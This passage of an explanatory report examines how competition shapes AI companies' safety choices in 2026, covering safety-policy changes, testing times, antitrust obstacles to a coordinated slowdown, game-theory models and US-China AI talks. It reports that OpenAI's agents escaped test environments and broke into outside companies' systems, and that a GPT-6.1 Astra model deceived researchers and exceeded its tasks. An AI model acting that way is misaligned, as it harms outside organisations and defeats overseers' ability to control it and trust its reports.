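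Anthropic blamed competition for the change. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In the policy, Anthropic argued more fully that if one developer paused while others went on without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. But Anthropic also wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it changed its policy because of what rivals might do.

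Anthropic also had reasons besides competition to revise its policy. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, said that the existing protections had taken great effort and that the highest security standards were not yet possible. Under the old policy, Anthropic might therefore have faced a long pause even without rivals, though a pause would have hurt it less. The old rules also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had reached a dangerous level, because doing so could trigger expensive protections or a pause.

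Williams and Freund had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and came to think that an honest policy was better than a promise the company would not keep. They still see a drawback, because breaking a promise to pause would have drawn public criticism, whereas Anthropic can now say in a published report that a model's risk is unacceptably high and deploy it anyway. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the added reporting.

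### Testing time and late safety documents

Companies rarely publish how long they test their models. The best-known figures come from the Financial Times article *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025), which drew on interviews with people familiar with the tests. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, but in April 2025 some had less than a week with o3, a more capable model. The sources blamed pressure to stay ahead of rivals, while OpenAI said automated tests and other efficiencies had shortened the work.

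Both explanations may be true. The important question is whether the shorter tests would still have found the same problems, and we can't tell that from the number of days alone. But one person who tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. A test of less than a week would probably miss problems like that unless automation made up for the lost time.

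Safety documents have also sometimes come out late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card, which describes the model's tests and limitations, about three weeks later. People were therefore using the model before outsiders could read about its tests. Google called the first release experimental and said it had already tested the model for safety, so the delay doesn't prove that it skipped any tests. Either competition or slow paperwork could plausibly explain why the model came out first.

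### Ignored warnings and training pauses at OpenAI

The clearest evidence that a company put a release date ahead of safety comes from OpenAI. Two employees emailed top executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, according to messages seen by The New York Times. The employees said OpenAI took no extra security measures, the newspaper reported on 29 September 2026 (reprinted by Business Standard as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security*, 2026). Months after the email exchange, in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into outside companies' systems. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had also failed to act on several warning signs in the weeks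 before the break-ins.

The emails are strong evidence because the executives gave their reason at the time, before anyone knew what would happen. They show pressure from a deadline, but not whether the deadline was set out of fear of a rival. Joshua Saxe, of the security company Abundant Security, blamed competition, describing OpenAI as a fast-growing lab that cared more about beating competitors than about strengthening its own infrastructure (quoted in 杨, 2026, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*).

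Some of the other failings look more like poor management. Independent researchers found flaws that let them read OpenAI employees' internal messages, and others that would have exposed the company's code and ChatGPT users' conversations. They said OpenAI at first disregarded their reports. It could probably have fixed such flaws without delaying a model. Google, Meta and Anthropic competed in the same market and also disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems, but OpenAI recorded the most incidents of worrying behaviour. Competition may help explain why all four had trouble, but not why OpenAI had more. The counts may also mislead, because a company that looks harder for incidents will find more.

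Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now runs the AI Futures Project, blamed poor security and careless training at OpenAI, but said the other companies were not much better. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company took every safety report seriously, had slowed some of its AI development and needed to improve its safety work faster.

Axios reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the summer breach had forced the company to pause training. In August, Miranda (2026) reported in *OpenAI detiene el entrenamiento de sus modelos de IA más avanzados* that OpenAI had halted training of its most advanced models for two weeks after finding safety risks in its next model, Astra. The two reports may describe the same pause. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, so any delay to that model was short.

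Later that month, OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been planned for the following month. OpenAI had expected the model to be much better at working without human help. According to Gangwar, who cited The Wall Street Journal, the model had failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. The decision shows that companies sometimes cancel a launch despite competitive pressure. But commercial self-interest could have led to the same decision, because customers might have rejected a model that lied to them and exceeded its instructions, and OpenAI was already under scrutiny for the summer's break-ins.

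### When companies held back

Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026 is a better test, because the ability that made the model valuable also made it dangerous. Mythos could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. Many customers would have paid for that ability, so Anthropic gave up revenue by not putting the model on general sale, though the public cannot tell how much.

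A simple model of a race, in which the first company to deploy wins, would not predict this choice. But motives other than concern for the public could explain it. If criminals had used Mythos to break into hospitals or banks, Anthropic would have faced lawsuits and probably new regulation. Announcing a model too powerful to sell freely also draws attention to its maker. And the restriction applied to deployment, so Anthropic could still use the model in its own work.

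Anthropic later made restricted access part of its product range. In November 2026 it released the same underlying model under two names (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anyone can buy Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply for Mythos. Selling two versions lets the company reach much of the market that a full restriction would close off, which makes this restraint easier to sustain.

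OpenAI's decision to delay its public share sale is harder to interpret. Basu reported that Altman said the company would wait until it could "make confident safety decisions". This suggests he expected public shareholders to make such decisions harder, which supports the idea that investors add to the pressure. But OpenAI was trying to raise at least $30 billion privately at the same time. A company that can raise that much privately gives up little by waiting, and private investors want growth too. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to wait, because it was dealing with bad publicity about its security.

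Anthropic's training delay of at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, affected development itself. The company was also moving more than 100 technical staff from its model-building teams to alignment, security and related work, on top of dozens already moved. But smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei expected it to make up "some (but far from all)" of the delay, according to the TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026). Anthropic had also released its strongest models three weeks before it announced the delay, so customers had new models to buy during it.

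The company's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, as Nolan reported. Perhaps investors thought that a more secure model would be worth more, or that a six-week delay would make little difference. They may also have been reacting to rumours that weekend of a breakthrough by Anthropic in defeating encryption, which the company had not confirmed and some experts doubted. One morning's trading in a newly listed stock isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. The rise is still evidence against the claim that investors will always punish a delay, though they might react very differently to a pause of a year.

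Lotz reported Amodei as saying that no security incident had prompted the delay. Criticism might have contributed to it. More than 100 people had protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and days earlier a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. A company that attracts staff and customers partly through its reputation for safety has a competitive reason to answer such criticism.

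### The race to the top

Amodei relies on this kind of competition to argue that Anthropic makes the whole industry safer through a race to the top, in which one company's safer practice pushes its rivals to match it. Many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Amodei writes that, "almost without fail", those companies become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have done so. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

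The mechanism is plausible because skilled researchers are scarce and companies compete hard for them. But the evidence for it comes mainly from the head of the company that benefits most from the argument. A rival may also become more interested in a practice without adopting it, and one that does adopt it may have other reasons.

Safety policies are the best-documented example. After Anthropic published its policy in 2023, 11 other companies adopted similar ones, many of them modelled on Anthropic's. This shows that one company's example can spread, but not that recruits or customers forced the others to act, because governments were also pressing for such policies. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish safety policies.

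Embedded evaluators raise the same difficulty. Anthropic and OpenAI have both agreed to host them, but both also signed the White House Accord, which calls for outside evaluators. Nobody can tell how much Anthropic's example influenced OpenAI's decision without knowing what OpenAI would have done if the government had applied no pressure.

The race to the top probably has less effect on safety measures that would slow a company down. A rival can copy a written policy or a method that Anthropic has published without falling behind, but it would lose six weeks by copying a six-week delay. Anthropic's own policy makes a similar distinction. If a competitor finds a better protection that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but will "not necessarily delay AI development and deployment" to do so.

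Amodei also acknowledges a conflict within the strategy, since a company has more influence over its rivals when it leads, but staying ahead speeds up the whole field. He says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and believes that its record supports the strategy overall. The safety researchers who broke with the company think it has done more to speed up the race. Settling the dispute would require knowing how fast and how carefully the other companies would have moved if Anthropic had never existed.

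## Why AI companies cannot easily agree to slow down together

AI companies could slow down without losing ground to each other if they all did so at the same time. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that studies catastrophic risks from technology, called on every AI lab to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its open letter, but no lab paused. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that none could be confident the others would follow. In 2026 the heads of several leading labs endorsed the idea of a slower pace, but the labs still had no reliable way to check on each other, and US law may forbid the kind of agreement most likely to work.

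### The statement, the essay and the replies

The employees' statement of 28 July asked for the tools to pace automated AI research, but did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, said they wanted the option of a pause, with a third party's support, rather than a pause itself (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

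The 1,171 people listed on *Pacing the Frontier* include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and several co-founders of Anthropic. Those who added comments did so in a personal capacity, without committing their employers. One of them, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, signed partly because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. Staff at each company could now see that their rivals' staff were worried too, which matters where each company would slow down only if it expected the others to. Schulman also wanted the labs to start designing a mechanism before the government got involved.

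On 12 September, Amodei published a plan. He had thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. Two things changed his mind. AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and OpenAI's agents had broken into other companies' systems. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet. His plan has three steps:

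1. Each frontier company admits embedded evaluators, which it can do without waiting for anyone else.
2. Frontier companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Amodei knew the second step might be illegal. He asked the US government to mediate between the labs, or at least issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in AP's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

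Elon Musk, who heads SpaceXAI, replied within about an hour that "Dario is right", although he had pointedly stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls to slow down. Altman agreed an hour and a half later. That evening, according to Berkowitz, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but added that "the details need working through". None of these replies set a limit on the pace of AI development or a penalty for exceeding it.

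Other executives disagreed. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that every lab already had the incentive to train its models safely and should act on its own. According to Huamani, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia said market forces were enough. Their argument holds only for harm that a company bears itself, and much larger harm would fall on outsiders.

### What has slowed since September

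Companies appear to have decided on their own to make the delays reported since then. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Anthropic wants other companies to delay training as it has, which suggests that they had not already agreed to. Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" and asked Congress for rules, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026).

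In late September, OpenAI paused training for a second time after its agents again escaped from a secure test environment, according to a Fortune headline of 26 September. Like the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, the pause was a response to problems with OpenAI's own models, and OpenAI might have paused even if Amodei had never written his essay.

Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for AI research would slow AI progress only slightly, even if every company adopted it. Amodei proposed 60 to 90 days for the whole industry. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests both versions in a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. Researchers lose little during each wait because they can keep using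 the best model already in service, which is only slightly worse. The exact figures depend on an uncertain forecast, but both delays are far shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for.

### When an agreement holds

If the prisoner's dilemma repeats, a company can retaliate against a broken promise, and that threat may deter its rival from breaking one. With the same payoffs as before, each company gets 3 per round if both are careful, 1 if both cut safety, and 5 if it alone cuts safety. Suppose the two agree to be careful until one finds out that the other has cheated, after which both cut safety permanently.

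Let δ be the weight that a company gives to the next period compared with the present one. At δ = 0.9, a payoff of 1 in the next period is worth 0.9 today, and the same payoff a period later is worth 0.81. A company that keeps its promise gets 3 in every period. A company that cheats gets 5 for k periods, until its rival finds out, and 1 in every period after that. Its weighted average is therefore 5 × (1 − δ^k) + 1 × δ^k, or 5 − 4δ^k. Keeping the promise is at least as good if

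3 ≥ 5 − 4δ^k, which means δ^k ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

At δ = 0.9, δ^k is about 0.53 after six periods and 0.48 after seven. The agreement holds only if cheating comes to light within six periods. Companies that care less about the future need faster detection:

| Weight on the next period (δ) | Latest discovery at which the agreement still holds |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 13 periods |
| 0.9 | 6 periods |
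| 0.8 | 3 periods |
| 0.7 | 1 period |
| Below 0.5 | It never holds |

A company will give the future little weight if it thinks the race may soon be over. Many supporters of a slowdown believe that AI is close to automating AI research and the first company to automate it could pull far ahead. That possibility is a good reason to want an agreement, but it also makes cheating more tempting.

A cheater may also keep part of its lead after the others find out. If it then gets 2 per period instead of 1, the required value of δ^k rises from 0.5 to about 0.67. At δ = 0.9, that gives the others only three periods to detect the cheating.

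A milder limit is easier to keep because companies gain less by breaking it. If cheating brought 4 instead of 5 and the other original payoffs stayed the same, the agreement would survive even if cheating took ten periods to discover. In a passage quoted in ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Amodei similarly argues that under a speed limit between countries, slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" sacrifices little strategic advantage. But a mild limit may not gain much time, as the estimate for the 14-day wait suggests.

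### Why rivals need outside checks, and what newcomers do

Rivals would struggle to catch a cheater quickly. They can see when a company releases a product, but not what it trains or how it uses a model in-house. A company could break the 14-day wait on the second day without releasing anything that revealed it. Its competitors might become suspicious months later, when its next model was surprisingly good, but they could not tell whether it had cheated or had better ideas, and a false accusation could destroy the agreement just as real cheating could.

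Musk has suggested that competitors review each other's new models for a week or two, since they have an incentive to keep each other honest. But they also have an incentive to exaggerate faults and hold a rival back. And a review of finished models would come too late to reveal during development that a company was breaking an agreement to slow down.

An outside assessor could look at internal records without passing trade secrets to competitors. If a period is a month and δ is 0.9, an agreement that fails when a breach takes eight months to discover would hold if discovery took two. The assessor would have to be free to tell the other members about a breach, because they could not respond if it confidentially warned only the cheater.

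Even perfect checks would not protect the agreement from companies that never joined. Suppose a newcomer takes customers from the careful members, reducing each member's payoff from 3 to 2 while the other payoffs stay the same. The required value of δ^k rises to (5 − 2)/(5 − 1) = 0.75, and at δ = 0.9 members must discover cheating within two periods. If the newcomer pushes their payoff down to 1, members do no better by cooperating than by racing, and the agreement collapses.

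Few newcomers can reach the frontier quickly, because training a leading model takes enormous amounts of money and computing power. But Meta has kept its distance from the slowdown talks, and developers in China would be outside any agreement among American companies. Companies in the agreement could protect themselves by making it harder for others to enter the market. This would help the agreement last, but would also give competition authorities a strong reason to challenge it.

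### The Sherman Act

Antitrust law is the body of US law against collusion and monopoly. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing how much they harm competition against how much they help it. Courts treat some agreements as illegal "per se", or automatically, because they are so likely to do harm. Once a plaintiff proves that such an agreement exists, the defendants cannot defend it by giving a good reason for it.

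Price-fixing is the best-known kind of agreement that is automatically illegal, and agreements to limit output usually are too. Companies that agreed to pause would be promising each other not to develop or release certain products. Felstead warns that a court could treat this as a limit on output.

A court might still apply the rule of reason. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court applied it to limits on televised college football because a sports league cannot exist without some agreement among its teams. The Court still struck the limits down. AI companies could argue that safe development also requires an agreement, but the comparison is weak because each company can build and sell a model without its rivals' help.

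Under the rule of reason, the companies would also struggle to defend an agreement to slow down on safety grounds. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided in favour of competition, so a court could consider whether an agreement helped or harmed competition, but not whether competition itself was too dangerous.

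The main argument for slowing AI together is that racing is dangerous, so a court might refuse to consider that argument even if it is true. The companies would do better to argue that common safety checks help competition, for example by letting customers compare products they could not otherwise judge. This argument supports a shared testing standard better than a promise to wait.

Felstead thinks courts might be more lenient towards frontier AI, because the harm could be catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who weren't customers. But a company's lawyers have to consider that it could still face years of litigation, claims for three times the actual damages, and lawsuits from state attorneys general, who can sue even if federal authorities decide not to prosecute.

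The legal risk also depends on how the companies design a pause. The researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett propose a scheme in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. A developer whose model fails stops work on it and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models. Work resumes once the model meets agreed safety thresholds. The table shows Felstead's view of the legal risk of each version and how well the repeated game suggests it would hold. The last row is Felstead's suggestion for avoiding the problem.

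| Version | Antitrust risk | Would it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement | Probably not under strong competition, because no company has promised anything |
| Each company signs its own contract with the same auditor, whose tests trigger pauses | Lower than for a formal pact, but one company's failed test still limits another's output | Better, if the auditor can see enough and report breaches |
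| The companies sign a formal agreement with each other | High, with a danger of automatic illegality | Better, if discovery is quick and outsiders are far behind |
| A statute requires the pause | Low, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy | Best within one country, if the state enforces it |

Mutual promises, a duty to notify rivals, inspections and penalties make a pause easier to keep. As Felstead points out, they would also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had made an agreement, and on what terms.

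### *Buist v. Anthropic*

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four consumers filed the first lawsuit, against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, in a federal court in northern California. They allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products and that this made subscriptions to Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini less valuable. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide, and are asking for triple damages and an order to stop the alleged conduct.

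The complaint relies on public statements and press reports, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance, and describe the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They use Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that he knew of the legal risk. They also cite Altman, who said two days after the essay that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption. They do not allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake, and under the *Professional Engineers* decision they may not need to.

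The plaintiffs' weakest point is probably proving that the companies agreed to anything. Executives can express the same opinion without promising each other anything. Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), a complaint must include facts that make an agreement plausible, and similar behaviour alone is not enough. Hassabis's remark about the details suggests that they had nothing specific to carry out yet. Their best evidence is a statement by OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. That work may have been ordinary safety research, but the plaintiffs could learn more if the court lets them demand internal documents.

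The plaintiffs would also have to show that the agreement harmed subscribers. Anthropic released its strongest models in November, and its later training delay seems to have been its own decision. Asking the government for new rules would not count against the companies, because US law generally protects joint lobbying and the plaintiffs say they do not object to it. The case appears to be at an early stage, with no ruling reported in news coverage up to early December 2026.

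### Exemption, guidance or legislation

To judge the arguments about changing the law, suppose several American developers promise each other to wait 60 days before using a new frontier model for AI research. An independent assessor checks that they wait and reports any breach to all of them, but shares no prices, customer data or product plans. Any developer may join or stay out, and the agreement expires after two years unless the members renew it.

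Amodei's "narrow waiver" might not cover this agreement, because a waiver for safety conversations would let the companies discuss a wait but not necessarily promise one another to observe it. AI companies have also approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. A broad exemption could cover the 60-day wait, but it might also protect agreements with no assessor or expiry date. Altman is right that companies can begin some safety work without any exemption, such as admitting evaluators on their own, but a mutual promise to slow down is legally much riskier.

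Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal agencies that enforce antitrust law. He suspects that the companies want protection from new competitors. He did not name Anthropic, and he stressed that he was giving a personal opinion. He said that companies that request both regulation and an antitrust exemption are "asking for barriers to entry" (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The Trump administration expresses the same suspicion with the phrase "moat-digging".

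The economic models partly support this worry. In Gan's model, the common rule that maximizes the labs' joint profits is also very slow. Companies might therefore want to slow down because it is safer, more profitable, or both, and outsiders would find it hard to tell which. The 60-day agreement, however, does not block newcomers and even gives them time to catch up. Ferguson's objection would be much stronger if the members later lobbied for rules that only large companies could afford.

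Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance from the agencies. The Justice Department, for example, can issue a business review letter, which states whether it currently intends to challenge a particular plan. One expert warned that industries have long used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Another, citing the *Professional Engineers* case, doubted that agencies are allowed to weigh safety against competition. The Chamber, the country's largest business lobby, chose the experts and published their views in November, so their answers are not a survey of the whole field. Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing legal routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate about a waiver suggests.

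A business review letter would suit the 60-day agreement because officials would have definite terms to examine. The letter would reduce the risk of a federal lawsuit, but customers and state attorneys general could still sue. The plaintiffs in *Buist* did not need an agency's permission to sue. Before the September essay, the Justice Department and the FTC had opened a joint inquiry into new guidance on cooperation between competitors. Felstead recommends that any new guidance explain when a pause would fall under the rule of reason. Such an explanation might persuade some judges, but it would not bind them.

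Other critics object to companies setting the pace at all. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make AI more dangerous, but does not think this justifies letting the industry regulate itself. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, their proposal was "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt to get rules that suit the regulated companies. Anthropic's delay partly meets that challenge, although a company that slows alone takes a risk that a common rule would remove.

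In the 60-day agreement, the independent assessor would judge whether the companies had complied. But the companies would still set the length of the wait, and they would probably make it too short because most of the harm from an accident would fall on others. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, raised a related concern when he welcomed deliberate pacing but insisted that a "handful of entities" must not control it. Adding academics or other countries to the talks would let outsiders express their views, but would not necessarily give them a vote.

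Felstead considers legislation the cleanest solution. If Congress required developers to stop when a model passed a specified level of capability, antitrust law would be much less of an obstacle, and American companies that had refused to join a voluntary agreement would have to comply too. But Felstead considers legislation the least likely option in the near term. Congress would have to decide where to set the limit, and someone with access to the models would have to determine when a company had reached it.

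## Why the United States and China each fear slowing alone

A US law could make every American developer slow down, but it would not bind developers in China. Senior American officials treat this as a reason to keep going. Vice President JD Vance warned that if the country paused to work on safety, Americans could end up "all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." (quoted in Arbel and Tokson, 2026, *The AI Race Isn’t Real*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in June 2026 that the biggest risk in AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). By September, he was warning that "nothing else would matter" if China won (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*).

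China faces a similar problem, though it is behind the United States. Washington can restrict China's supply of advanced chips, so if China slowed alone, it would fall further behind and could not be sure of catching up.

### The security dilemma

In a security dilemma, one state's defensive measures look threatening to another, which responds in kind, and both end up less secure. Arbel and Tokson argue that AI investment works this way because each country takes the other's spending as a sign of aggressive intent.

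Precautions can look like preparation for conflict. If the US government tests AI models for the ability to break into computer networks, the tests help protect hospitals and banks, but the government also learns which models would make good weapons. An offer to talk can also arouse suspicion. Asia Times (2026) reported that, before the leaders' September summit, Chinese state media and commentators claimed the Trump administration wanted AI talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand.

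The political scientist Andrew Kydd studied this kind of mistrust with formal models in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). The simplified version here uses invented payoffs. Each state either holds back or races, and a cautious state values the outcomes like this:

| | The other state holds back | The other state races |
|---|---|---|
| **It holds back** | 4 | 0 |
| **It races** | 3 | 1 |

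Unlike the companies in the prisoner's dilemma, a cautious state prefers mutual restraint to getting ahead. But the other state may be ambitious, meaning that it would get 5 from racing alone and will therefore race whatever happens. Let p be the probability that the other state holds back. For a cautious state, holding back is worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p. It holds back only if

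4p ≥ 1 + 2p, which means p ≥ 0.5.

Two cautious states will therefore race if each thinks the other is probably ambitious.

Military uses make this worse. If falling behind could mean losing a war, the payoff for holding back while the other races might be −4 instead of 0. A cautious state would then hold back only if it were at least 83% sure the other would too. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has similarly said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Arbel and Tokson doubt that even very advanced AI could neutralise China's nuclear weapons, because many of the systems that control them are not connected to networks. But they warn that a state might attack first if it merely believed its rival was about to gain that ability.

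Inspections would help if they exposed racing early enough for the other side to respond. If they raised a cautious state's payoff for slowing alone from −4 back to 0, it would again need only 50% confidence that the other side would slow too. Promises and friendly gestures do less, because an ambitious state gains even more from appearing trustworthy. Its payoff rises from 1 to 5 if the other side trusts it, while a cautious state's rises from 1 to 4. Admitting inspectors is more convincing, because a cautious state gives up some secrecy but an ambitious one loses its chance to race unnoticed.

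Military secrecy makes inspections hard to arrange. A state that opened its military data centres to prove its compliance might also reveal its weaknesses. If it kept them closed, the other side would have to guess what it was training there.

### How much delay a lead allows

According to a common argument, a country can safely slow down only by as much as its lead, which is the time a follower would need to reach the leader's present capability. Suppose the US leads by 9 months and stops developing more capable models for 6 months, while China continues at its usual speed. The US lead would shrink to 3 months. If the pause lasted 10 months, China would catch up and could move ahead.

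The lead itself can change, as these invented cases show:

| What changes | China's time to catch up at the start | Result of a 6-month US delay |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 months | The US still leads by 3 months |
| Copying saves China 4 months of work | 5 months | China catches up after 5 months |
| A US company releases an open-weight model that is 4 months behind the best | 4 months | China catches up after 4 months |
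| Chip controls cut China's speed by a third | 13.5 months | The US still leads by 7.5 months |
| Copying saves 4 months, and chip controls cut speed by a third | 7.5 months | The US still leads by 1.5 months |

A developer can copy another's model through distillation, which means training its own model on the other's outputs. Anthropic has documented more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which it attributed to the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. Open-weight models are even easier to build on, because anyone can download the numbers that determine how they behave. DeepSeek built some versions of its R1 model on Meta's open-weight Llama.

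Copying helps a follower catch up but not pass the leader. In the second case, China would have only one month left to move ahead, and would have to rely on its own research to do it.

Delaying deployment has a different effect from delaying development. If American companies finished their models on time but released them six months late, Chinese companies would have less to copy, and the US lead might even grow. But American companies would lose sales, and foreign customers might switch to Chinese models.

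*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the American lead over the nearest Chinese company at about six months, which is how long the United States might be able to pause alone before that company caught up. The paper came out in November 2025 from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that favours halting the development of superintelligence. The estimate uses public comparisons of models, which leave out anything developers keep in-house. By July 2026, Axios was reporting that open-weight models were closing the gap.

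If the lead is still about six months, the US could not take the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for on its own without falling behind. He writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time without sacrificing the US lead. That could be true if China slowed too, if chip controls held China back, or if American developers slowed only slightly.

The argument gives people who want a slowdown a reason to support chip controls, since a longer American lead allows a longer delay. But chip controls also make China more suspicious of American motives, so they may give the US more time to slow down alone while making a joint slowdown harder to negotiate.

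### Talks and restrictions in 2026

The two governments discussed AI risks several times in 2026, while the US tightened its restrictions on chips. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed these risks in Beijing in May. A research centre at Fudan University argued in *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) that the meeting had helped the two countries approach AI more pragmatically, although their competition in advanced technology was intensifying.

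US and Chinese officials held talks on AI shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington in September, according to *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) from Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) had described the planned talks as the first US–China dialogue on AI under the Trump administration. During the visit, the leaders agreed to establish a regular AI dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, both listed among eight outcomes in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

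The incident channel could keep one government from mistaking an accident for an attack. If American AI agents escaped and broke into Chinese companies, as OpenAI's agents broke into American ones, Beijing might think the break-in was deliberate unless Washington quickly warned it otherwise. But Washington would have to know what American companies' agents had done and be willing to admit it. Two months later, the governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

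Neither the channel nor the dialogue limits how fast either country develops AI. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy note in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. Wang Zichen, of the Beijing think tank Center for China and Globalization, was more hopeful about the relationship as a whole. In ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), he saw the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management as an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized".

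Trump agreed to the incident channel in September but said then that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve US leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). These positions are consistent if he will accept only measures that do little to reduce the US lead.

On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Afterwards, Bessent said that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American labs to keep their lead, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

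Bessent also announced that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action that uses AI. The Chinese account of the meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention a military agreement. It reports more generally that Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. Even if both sides understand the agreement the same way, neither can easily check whether the other is keeping it. A foreign observer of a missile launch cannot tell whether an officer weighed the decision, approved a computer's recommendation without reading it, or played no part.

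### The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic

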